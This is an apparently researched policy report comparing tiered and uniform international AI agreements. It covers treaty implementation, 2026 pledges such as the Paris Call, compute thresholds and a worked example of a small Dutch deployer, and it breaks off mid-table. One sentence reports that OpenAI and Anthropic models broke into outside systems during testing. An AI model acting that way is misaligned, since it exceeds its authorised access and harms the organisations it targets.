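# Tiered and uniform international agreements on AI: binding disclosure for frontier developers, voluntary codes for lower-risk deployers

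## How an international agreement on AI reaches a company

An international agreement on artificial intelligence is a text in which states, sometimes together with companies, set out how they will develop, use or supervise AI systems. Governments had produced several by the end of 2026, but none of the known ones puts a legally binding duty specifically on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability.

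Far more organisations use such models than train them. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system or offers it to others, whether or not it trained the underlying model. A hospital that runs a chatbot on an OpenAI model is a deployer. OpenAI is a developer, and also a deployer when it offers ChatGPT to the public.

Negotiators who want a binding agreement can choose between two broad designs. A uniform agreement puts the same duties on everyone within its scope. The tiered agreement that this report examines puts binding duties on frontier developers, above all to disclose information about their models, while deployers of lower-risk systems follow voluntary codes. Under either design, somebody has to turn the text that governments sign into rules that companies must obey.

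### From treaty to company

A treaty binds states. If thirty governments sign a treaty requiring frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within three days, their signatures alone do not oblige any company to report anything. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how treaties work, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty only has to refrain from acts that would defeat that treaty's purpose. The state takes on the full duty once it has ratified, usually with its parliament's approval, and enough other states have ratified for the treaty to enter into force.

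A treaty places the duty on the state, which has to apply it to companies through domestic law, a step lawyers call national implementation. In the United Kingdom, Parliament must legislate before a treaty can change anyone's rights or duties in the courts. The Dutch constitution lets some treaty provisions take effect directly, but a reporting duty would still need an agency to receive the reports and a penalty for failing to file them, and treaties rarely provide either. The legislature therefore passes a statute and gives a regulator power to apply it, and the company deals with that regulator. The European Union can join some treaties in its own right and implement them through an EU regulation, which binds companies in all 27 member countries without separate national statutes.

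If a developer conceals an incident, the regulator can fine it under national law. Other states normally have no claim against the company, but they do have one against its home state if that state never passed or never enforced the required statute. They can protest, use any dispute procedure in the treaty, or in serious cases suspend their own treaty obligations. A developer's legal exposure therefore depends heavily on which governments have jurisdiction over it. If its home state stays out of the treaty, the developer has no obligations there under the treaty, though a participating state can still impose conditions on foreign developers that sell in its market. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so those two governments' decisions matter most.

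Because this route is slow, governments and companies often use instruments that skip most of it.

| Instrument | Who takes on the commitment | What follows from a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | States that ratify; companies only through national law | Legal responsibility of the state towards other parties; penalties for companies where national law provides them |
| Political declaration | Governments or individual leaders | Criticism and loss of trust, but no legal claim |
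| Company pledge | The companies that sign | Damage to reputation; sometimes action under a separate law |
| Voluntary code | Any organisation that chooses to adopt it | Usually no more than losing the right to claim adherence, if anyone checks |

The pledges and voluntary codes in the bottom half of the table can still acquire some legal weight. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public promises mislead consumers, under a law that isn't about AI. A legislature can also copy a voluntary code into a statute. Until something like that happens, a company can leave a pledge or a code whenever it likes.

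### The Council of Europe Convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the closest thing to a general treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. Signatories include Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay, the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Parties must keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide for risk and impact assessments and give people a way to challenge AI-driven decisions. These duties do not cover national security or defence.

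The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For every other company, including a frontier developer that sells to the public, Article 3 requires each party to "address risks and impacts" from the activities of private actors and to file a declaration explaining how. A party can either apply "the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to private actors or take "other appropriate measures to fulfil the obligation". It may amend its declaration at any time.

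The same treaty could therefore affect two companies doing the same work quite differently. In a state that takes the first option, a developer would face national rules that apply the Convention's principles, such as transparency and accountability, and its requirements on risk assessment. In a state that takes the second, the government might rely on existing consumer or sector laws, perhaps with added guidance, so long as it can argue that the result conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. The text leaves this choice to each state, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that campaigns for ratification, has urged governments to commit to including the private sector fully.

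The Convention places the same obligation on all parties, but companies face uniform rules only if the parties make the same choices about how to meet it. Article 1 allows for some tiering because it calls for measures that are "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm. However, the negotiators left the grading to each state and set no threshold that would single out frontier developers.

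The Convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and a three-month waiting period. It appears not to have entered into force by mid-2026. Signatures do not count towards the five, so the American signature of September 2024 puts no duty on American companies and does not bring the treaty closer to taking effect.

### What leaders and companies signed in late 2026

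PYMNTS, a payments and finance news site, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing in the summer of 2026, and that some of the targeted organisations never noticed. Political interest in frontier developers was already growing. At the G7 summit in France in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails and should not leave the task to technology companies. SecurityWeek reported that the Trump administration had issued a directive the week before to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. The US government had authority over the company and acted without waiting for a treaty.

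On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories represent the European Commission and 20 states, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification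 and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders use the word "mandatory" in a demand addressed to companies, but their statement cannot impose a duty. It identifies neither a law that would contain the duty nor an authority that would enforce it. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement is not binding, creates no UN agency and leaves the thresholds unspecified; governments would have to negotiate all of this later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the initial signatories.

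*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that by the next day President Trump had used a speech at the UN to reject what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The signatories themselves varied in their enthusiasm for leading the effort. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether his country was taking a leadership role, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on chatbots.

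On 25 September, however, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The arrangement gives the two governments that matter most a place to discuss incidents, but no company has signed it, and neither government has presented it as a source of legal duties for developers.

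Four days later Trump and the leaders of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is a domestic pledge, but its signatories include several of the developers that any treaty would have to reach. They state that each company "should implement" four layers of controls and audits, including internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

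In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) compares the Accord with the agreements CFIUS negotiates. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security risks, and by law the conditions it agrees with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The commentator finds nothing in the Accord that compels the six companies to change their behaviour or alters their commercial incentives. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, and a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can show that a signatory has broken a commitment worded that way. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards and best practices.

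The comparison is slightly unfair to the White House, since a company negotiating with CFIUS usually wants approval for a deal and the six companies needed no such approval, but it is still useful for seeing what the Accord lacks. PYMNTS adds that the Accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. A company could therefore comply fully without the public learning anything about its models. The European Central Bank, by contrast, already supervises the largest eurozone banks by law, so it was able to give them until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks.

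### The Paris Call

The most detailed of the new commitments is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France announced on 9 November at a meeting of about fifty participants, many of them attending by video. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper drawing on a communiqué from the French president's office, describes it as a follow-up to the June summit.

Here the duties differ by role. Developers of advanced models commit to informing the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, helping qualified independent experts evaluate them, setting up ways to interrupt their operation, and strengthening internal oversight. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and commit to clarifying who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. All signatories commit to a common evaluation framework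 that pays particular attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control over AI systems. They will publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats in a shared public repository, and strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents.

A treaty negotiator could use much of this as the list of duties for an upper tier, but the signatories have not agreed on any way to hold each other to it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué contains neither a timetable nor sanctions, and the Canadian broadcaster Global News calls the text non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had "nothing against anything in the statement". He objected that no regulator would follow it up and that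 voluntary standards in the AI industry had failed before.

The French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments of this kind, although sixteen companies had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The newer feature seems to be that heads of government and company executives signed the same text. It is a political declaration for the governments and a pledge for the companies, and the relationship between the two groups can be awkward. For example, shortly before the Canadian government signed alongside Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, it had announced that it would invest $1.6 billion in the company.

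News reports differ on which states signed. The fullest list is in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report that relays an announcement by the Canadian Prime Minister's Office. It lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil-society bodies (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri). Global News counts Japan among the endorsers, probably by mistake. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a German agency report based on information from the Élysée, has the same six states as signatories and lists Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone only as participants in the meeting. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed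 after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which would fit with Japan attending but not signing.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined the meeting, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the American and Chinese governments among the absentees, along with Google and Meta. dpa-AFX observed that the official list of participants did not include an EU representative either. Five of the six states had already signed the Call for Control, so Paris added only France to that group. Both texts remain open to further endorsements. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a main focus when his country chairs the G20 in 2027.

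OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. No Chinese developer signed either. The international commitments are voluntary for all of these companies.

Some of the same companies nevertheless have binding duties under domestic and EU law. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. No treaty required the EU or California to pass these laws, and both remain free to weaken them. A treaty like those some researchers have drafted would limit that freedom, because each participating country would be obliged to the others to keep and enforce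 such a law.

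## What "tiered" and "uniform" mean, and the possible designs

A tiered agreement gives different duties to different classes of state, company, model or activity, whereas a uniform one treats everyone within its scope alike. Both definitions depend on scope, meaning everyone and everything the agreement covers. For example, a treaty whose only provision requires all developers of models above a certain size to report serious incidents is uniform, because every developer within its scope has the same duty. If negotiators add a voluntary code for hospitals and banks that use those models, the treaty becomes tiered, even though the developers' duties have not changed.

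In an agreement that mixes law with voluntary codes, actors with binding duties form the upper tier, and those with only a code to follow form the lower tier. A threshold is the measured value at which an actor or model enters the upper tier. Most proposals for AI measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times that of GPT-2. GPT-4 would therefore have been in the upper tier under a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP but not under one of 10²⁶.

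### Four things that negotiators can tier

Duties can differ between the states that join. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, for example, set binding emission targets only for industrialised countries. An AI treaty could likewise require inspections in the United States and China and exempt countries that have no frontier developer. A treaty can also give some states more voting power and still impose the same duties on all of them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reserves five of the fifteen seats on its governing council for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Every party would have to ban the same training runs, so the draft is uniform across states.

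Negotiators can also assign tiers to companies, by size, revenue or role, or to models and activities. For a company with many products, such as Google, placing the whole company in the upper tier could extend its duties to everything it builds, including a spam filter, while placing only its Gemini models there would exclude the filter. But under sorting by model, even a rich company with a poor safety record has no duties for a model just below the threshold.

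Finally, the legal force of a duty can vary separately from its weight. People often confuse the two, but a light duty can still be law. The EU's AI Act requires documentation from providers of general-purpose models and adds heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act is tiered by model, and both tiers are binding.

A treaty can be uniform in one of these respects and tiered in another. For example, a treaty could require each party to make any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP file a safety report, and to encourage all other organisations to follow a code of practice. Uruguay and the United States would have the same obligations, but companies would face two tiers that differ in the models they cover and in legal force. The American regulator would receive reports from several developers, while the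 Uruguayan regulator might never receive any.

A treaty that requires every organisation developing or using AI to take measures proportionate to the risk is harder to classify as tiered or uniform. The wording is uniform, but somebody has to decide what it requires of a hospital and of OpenAI. One country's regulator might demand a yearly external audit of hospital software, while another might accept a two-page self-assessment. Both could claim to be applying the treaty correctly, and other governments would struggle to show that either was wrong. The tiers exist, but officials create them after the treaty is in force, or companies do if nobody checks. The Council of Europe Convention works this way because it lets each state decide how to grade the measures.

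In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) show how negotiators could use proportionality and keep more control over it. They define risk as likelihood multiplied by severity and divide the decision between two bodies. A political council would decide how much risk the world should tolerate, and a scientific commission would assess how much risk a given type of system creates. The council could look to other industries for a numerical limit. For instance, regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant to stay below one in 10,000 per year. The commission's work is the weak point because, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit, the methods for assessing AI systems are still at an early stage.

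### Five designs and an imaginary company

Negotiators could combine these kinds of tiering in many ways, but most of the realistic options are versions of five designs.

| Design | Who has binding duties | Who sets the line | How the line changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One uniform treaty | Everyone in scope, through national law | Negotiators, when they define the scope; regulators, if duties are "proportionate" | By amendment, which states usually have to ratify, unless the treaty delegates the task |
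| One treaty with two tiers | Actors above the threshold | Negotiators, in the text or an annex | By vote of a treaty body, if the text allows it |
| Framework convention with a frontier protocol | All parties in general terms; frontier developers in states that join the protocol | The protocol's parties, or a body they create | By a decision under the protocol, without reopening the convention |
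| Separate treaty and voluntary code | Frontier developers only | The treaty's parties; the code's drafters choose their own audience | Separately for each text |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Companies, under the laws of certified states | An international standards body | The body revises its standard and states update their laws to stay certified |

An imaginary Dutch firm illustrates what the differences mean for a company that trains no frontier model. It has sixty employees and sells hospitals a program that drafts discharge letters. For most customers, the program sends a doctor's notes to an OpenAI model over the internet. Some hospitals refuse to send patient records to an American company, so for them the firm takes a smaller open-weight model (one that anybody can download), trains it further on medical text, and runs it on three of its own servers, each with eight Nvidia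 H100 chips. The example assumes that European law on patient data applies to the firm under every design and that the Netherlands joins every agreement.

### One uniform treaty

A treaty that put the same duties on everyone who develops or uses AI would treat the Dutch firm like OpenAI. If it required outside tests of whether a model could help with bioweapons, a company of sixty people would have to pay for tests of a model that OpenAI has already tested. Negotiators could weaken the duty until small firms can bear it, but it would then have little effect on OpenAI. They could also add the word "proportionate" and let regulators create the tiers. None of the proposals discussed here is uniform in this broad sense.

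*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that is close to uniform within a much narrower scope. It sets a single compute threshold and applies the same requirements to every model above it, whether the developer is a company or a government and whether the purpose is civilian or military. Unlike several other proposals, it would not exempt an international research institute.

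Above the threshold, public bodies would test each model during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's information security and risk management. If the public testers found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make sure development paused. Cloud providers would have to verify who their customers are and report how much compute they use.

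Scholefield and colleagues give no figure for the threshold. They would let AI safety institutes set and revise it. These government bodies test advanced models in countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan. Revising the threshold this way is much faster than amending a treaty, but a government without an institute would have to create one or accept a threshold set by foreign agencies. China had no official national institute when they wrote in early 2025, and they consider its participation essential.

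The Dutch firm would have no audit duties under this treaty. If it rented computing power to adapt its model, the cloud provider would report how much the firm used. The treaty would affect the firm more seriously if a safety institute halted work on the OpenAI model it planned to use next.

### One treaty with two tiers

A single treaty can also contain both tiers. In a mild version, OpenAI would have to file reports with a regulator, and the Dutch firm could adopt a code that recommends checking draft letters for errors before a hospital relies on them. The firm would mostly need to know that its training stayed below the threshold.

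The existing drafts with several tiers are far stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

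The upper limit is below the compute used to train some models that were already available in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because fewer governments would have to agree to a change.

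*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses the same two figures for training a new model, adds a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, and sets up a different oversight process. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state would have to give a new International Superintelligence Agency all the training code, an estimate of the compute, and supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within thirty days, though the agency could extend that period.

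The agency's director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of those voting on the fifteen-member council approved it. A two-thirds majority of the council could authorise exceptions for particular activities, and the draft gives medical technology as an example.

At first sight, neither text would affect the Dutch firm. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens (fragments of words) would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is 4% of the level at which monitoring begins.

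The firm's servers are a bigger problem, because both texts require any concentration of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. The firm has 24. *A Tentative Draft* lists three eight-chip servers in one building as an example of what it covers. The firm would have to move its servers to a declared site that international inspectors could enter. It could not split them up to get below the limit, because *A Tentative Draft* forbids that. The exception for medical technology applies to training runs, so it would not help. A company that is clearly below a treaty's threshold for models can therefore still be covered by its threshold for hardware.

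### A framework convention with a binding frontier protocol

A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on objectives, principles and a procedure for negotiating more specific commitments later. They put those commitments in protocols, which are separate treaties under the convention. A state that has ratified the convention is bound by a protocol only if it joins the protocol too. The United States, for example, ratified the UN climate convention but not the Kyoto Protocol.

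This structure lets governments agree quickly on general aims and postpone the hardest arguments, possibly indefinitely. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, two legal researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, therefore recommend that an AI convention list its intended protocols from the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols, on subjects that range from access to AI tools to military use. They would begin with one on global public safety, which would sort AI systems into four tiers:

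- Systems with negligible risk to global safety need no common international restrictions, though states can regulate them as they like.
- Systems with manageable risk require a licence for everyone involved in their development or use. National authorities could issue the licences, but under common standards.
- Systems with tolerable risk may exist only in an international joint laboratory, so that competition does not tempt companies or countries to neglect safety.
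- Nobody may develop systems with unacceptable risk until adequate safety and control measures exist.

The commission would keep its risk assessments up to date and the council could change the tier boundaries, so a model could change tier without a new treaty. Where scientists disagreed, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate, which would tend to put poorly understood models in higher tiers. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, few systems would ever need the joint laboratory. If capabilities advanced quickly and nobody could control them reliably, even the laboratory would refrain from training the most powerful models.

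How the protocol affects the Dutch firm depends almost entirely on how the commission classifies the OpenAI model. If the model is in the lowest tier, the firm has no duties under the protocol. If the commission finds a manageable risk, the firm needs a licence, because the requirement covers users as well as developers. If the model is one tier higher, the firm loses access to it. The firm's duties can therefore change even if the firm does nothing differently. A deployer that expects only a voluntary code has reason to read this kind of protocol carefully, because a model's tier can also impose binding duties on its users.

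States could join the convention without joining the protocol. If the Netherlands joined the protocol and the United States did not, the Dutch firm would need a licence to use OpenAI's model, even though OpenAI would have no duties under the protocol at home. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that a core group of states might start alone, but they think the protocol should eventually apply everywhere.

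### A separate treaty beside a voluntary code

Governments could also keep the two tiers in separate texts, with a treaty for frontier developers and a code that any deployer may adopt. If negotiations on one collapsed, the other would survive. The code's drafters could update it every year without parliamentary approval, and if the code failed, no state would be in breach of the treaty.

None of the proposals discussed here sets out this combination, but governments could end up with it unplanned, because voluntary texts already exist and a treaty might come later. Scholefield and colleagues describe several researchers who doubt that a treaty is feasible soon and would rather strengthen existing declarations, standards and codes. Some of these researchers hope that binding agreements will follow. The best-known international code, the G7 code of conduct from the 2023 Hiroshima AI Process,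 would not fit the lower tier very well, because it is for organisations that develop advanced AI systems and so overlaps with the upper tier. Governments would probably need a new code for hospitals, banks and their software suppliers.

The Dutch firm would have the lightest legal burden under this design. It might adopt the code because hospitals prefer suppliers that do, and it could leave whenever it wanted. Nobody could use the code to move the firm into the upper tier. The risk is that some companies would fit neither the treaty nor the code. For example, another company might train a powerful open-weight model further and make it much better at finding flaws in hospital networks. If its training run was far below the treaty's threshold and the code's drafters had only ordinary users in mind, the company would have no duties under the treaty and no suitable code to follow.

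### Certification of whole jurisdictions

A certification scheme pressures states through trade. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards together with national regulators. It would certify countries rather than individual companies, based on whether each country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Certified countries would prohibit imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

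Civil aviation already works similarly. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar the airlines of a country that fails. According to Trager and colleagues, the proposed AI organisation would not need special powers under a treaty, because states would comply to protect their trade. In a stricter version, a country could be certified only if its own laws contained the same trade restrictions. Even if the international standard were not legally binding, companies in a state that ignored it could lose customers and suppliers.

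Companies in each certified country would have ordinary legal duties. Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system with separate thresholds for models, AI firms and data centres. A developer planning to train a model with more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to tell its own regulator about its training method, data and hardware. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to refuse service to unlicensed AI firms. Because companies would deal with their home regulator, foreign officials would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. A small country that could not afford a specialised regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor firms on its behalf.

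Belfield proposes a similar arrangement with a narrower form of pressure. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor national rules for frontier developers, and a Secure Chips Agreement would prevent states without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. He uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and thinks international governance can concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. He also considers a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models themselves.

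With the Netherlands certified, the Dutch firm can sell its program in other certified countries, and its 24 chips are too few to require a data-centre licence. But if the United States were not certified, the firm's product would contain AI from an uncertified country, and other members could refuse to import it under Trager and colleagues' scheme. The firm would have to replace the OpenAI model although it had broken no rule. Even with the United States certified, data-centre operators would have to report customers that use frontier models for "high-risk uses". If regulators put medical software in that category, those reports would include the firm.

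### Disclosure, limits and prohibitions

The proposals differ in severity as much as in structure.

| Proposal | Design | Threshold | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Uniform treaty with a narrow scope | One compute threshold, no figure given | Audits and access for public testers; a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| Scher and colleagues | One treaty with several tiers | 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring, then prohibition |
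| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | One treaty with several tiers | 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training | Advance reports and agency approval, then prohibition |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Framework convention with a protocol | Four levels of risk, no figures given | Licence, then confinement to a joint laboratory, then prohibition |
| Trager and colleagues | Certification with trade restrictions | 10²⁴ FLOP, as an example | Advance information to a national regulator; licence |
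| Belfield | Certification with chip restrictions | 10²⁶ FLOP | Notice of training runs, security information and test results; later, possibly approval |

Other drafts widen the range of thresholds. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would begin regulation at anywhere from 10²¹ FLOP, suggested by the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to ten thousand times that figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI.

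The proposals also disagree about whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, developers could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would need about 240 times as much today. To hold the danger constant, a treaty body would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would eventually cover small companies. This is one reason Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems. His approach keeps the upper tier small but exempts increasingly capable models. The power to change the threshold may therefore matter more than its initial level.

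Belfield's opening steps come closest to a treaty based on disclosure. Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Trager and colleagues also rely heavily on information, but they make providing it a condition of a licence, which a regulator could refuse. Scholefield and colleagues combine access for auditors with a power to halt development. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit a system based on its assessed risk. The two drafts with a 10²⁴ limit prohibit training above that size, normally without requiring evidence about the particular model.

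All six proposals require more than disclosure, and none appears to include a voluntary code for deployers. An agreement that required only disclosure from frontier developers and left deployers to voluntary codes would be milder than any of them. That is understandable, since most of these researchers are trying to prevent catastrophes, and disclosure alone doesn't stop a developer from building a dangerous model.

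Some of them nevertheless see transparency as a sensible place to start. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and describe a staged route that begins with confidence-building and transparency measures. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against smaller first steps, arguing that the danger is already clear and the evidence may not improve much before it is too late. The disagreement is partly about how much time is left and partly about politics. A disclosure treaty could be a useful first stage if governments use what developers disclose to justify stronger rules, but it could delay the limits these researchers consider necessary if governments sign it and do nothing more.

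## Deciding which developers are bound

A tiered treaty needs a test that separates OpenAI from a hospital software firm, and companies will look for ways around it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets out some of what a good test requires. Officials must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the question is to answer, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a public database of AI laws.

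A test should also have some connection to danger. None of the five candidates below meets all of these conditions.

| Test | What it measures | When people can know the result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Misses capable models that needed little training compute |
| Measured capability | Performance on tests of dangerous skills | Partly during training, mostly afterwards | The tests are immature |
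| Revenue or research spending | Size of the company | Revenue after the year ends; spending partly in advance, from budgets | Reveals little about any one model |
| Number of users | Reach | After release | A model with few users can be dangerous |
| Designation by an authority | Whatever the authority's criteria cover | When the authority decides | Slow, and open to lobbying and lawsuits |

### Why lawmakers start with compute

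*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why training compute is an attractive basis for a threshold. Compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and regulators can define and measure it fairly easily. The most compute-intensive models also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a threshold at that level automatically exempts small developers.

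The other advantage of using compute is that developers plan it months in advance, so a regulator can ask questions before a training run begins. Belfield accepts that a capability test would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, when it may already have caused harm or been stolen.

Compute is only a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that no finding in machine learning shows that models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP are especially likely to have catastrophic potential. Supporters of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, chose that threshold to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

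In September 2024, however, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have been below the bill's threshold.

As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, progress used to depend on scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Governments could see who was buying the chips and energy, and they could roughly predict the result from scaling laws, which relate compute to performance. If more of the improvement comes from other methods, regulators get less warning and their predictions become less reliable.

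### Capability, users and designation

A capability test checks, for example, whether a model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Scholefield and colleagues explain that regulators can't yet rely on such tests alone, because small changes to a prompt can alter the score considerably and nobody can anticipate every dangerous skill. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe.

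Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably not dangerous in that respect, but one that passes may still be of little use to somebody in a laboratory. He suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Such a trial could justify a pause in development, but it would be far too slow and expensive for sorting every new model into a tier.

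Users are easier to count, though companies can dispute the count. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, argued that the European Commission had counted too many of its visitors, but the EU's General Court ruled against it in 2025.

A threshold based on user numbers makes sense for harms that grow with an audience, such as mass manipulation, but works badly for weapons or hacking. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. A threshold of 45 million users would have exempted Mythos because Anthropic had cautiously limited who could use it.

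Designation lets an authority use all of this evidence and cover a model that any formula would miss, but companies can't know their status until officials decide. Under a treaty, the United States is unlikely to let an international agency decide on its own that an American company has new legal duties, so designation would probably have to come from the company's home regulator. That regulator might be reluctant to burden a national champion.

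### The lines in current law

The EU and three American states have all chosen training compute as the main entry test.

| Law | Compute threshold | Company test | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
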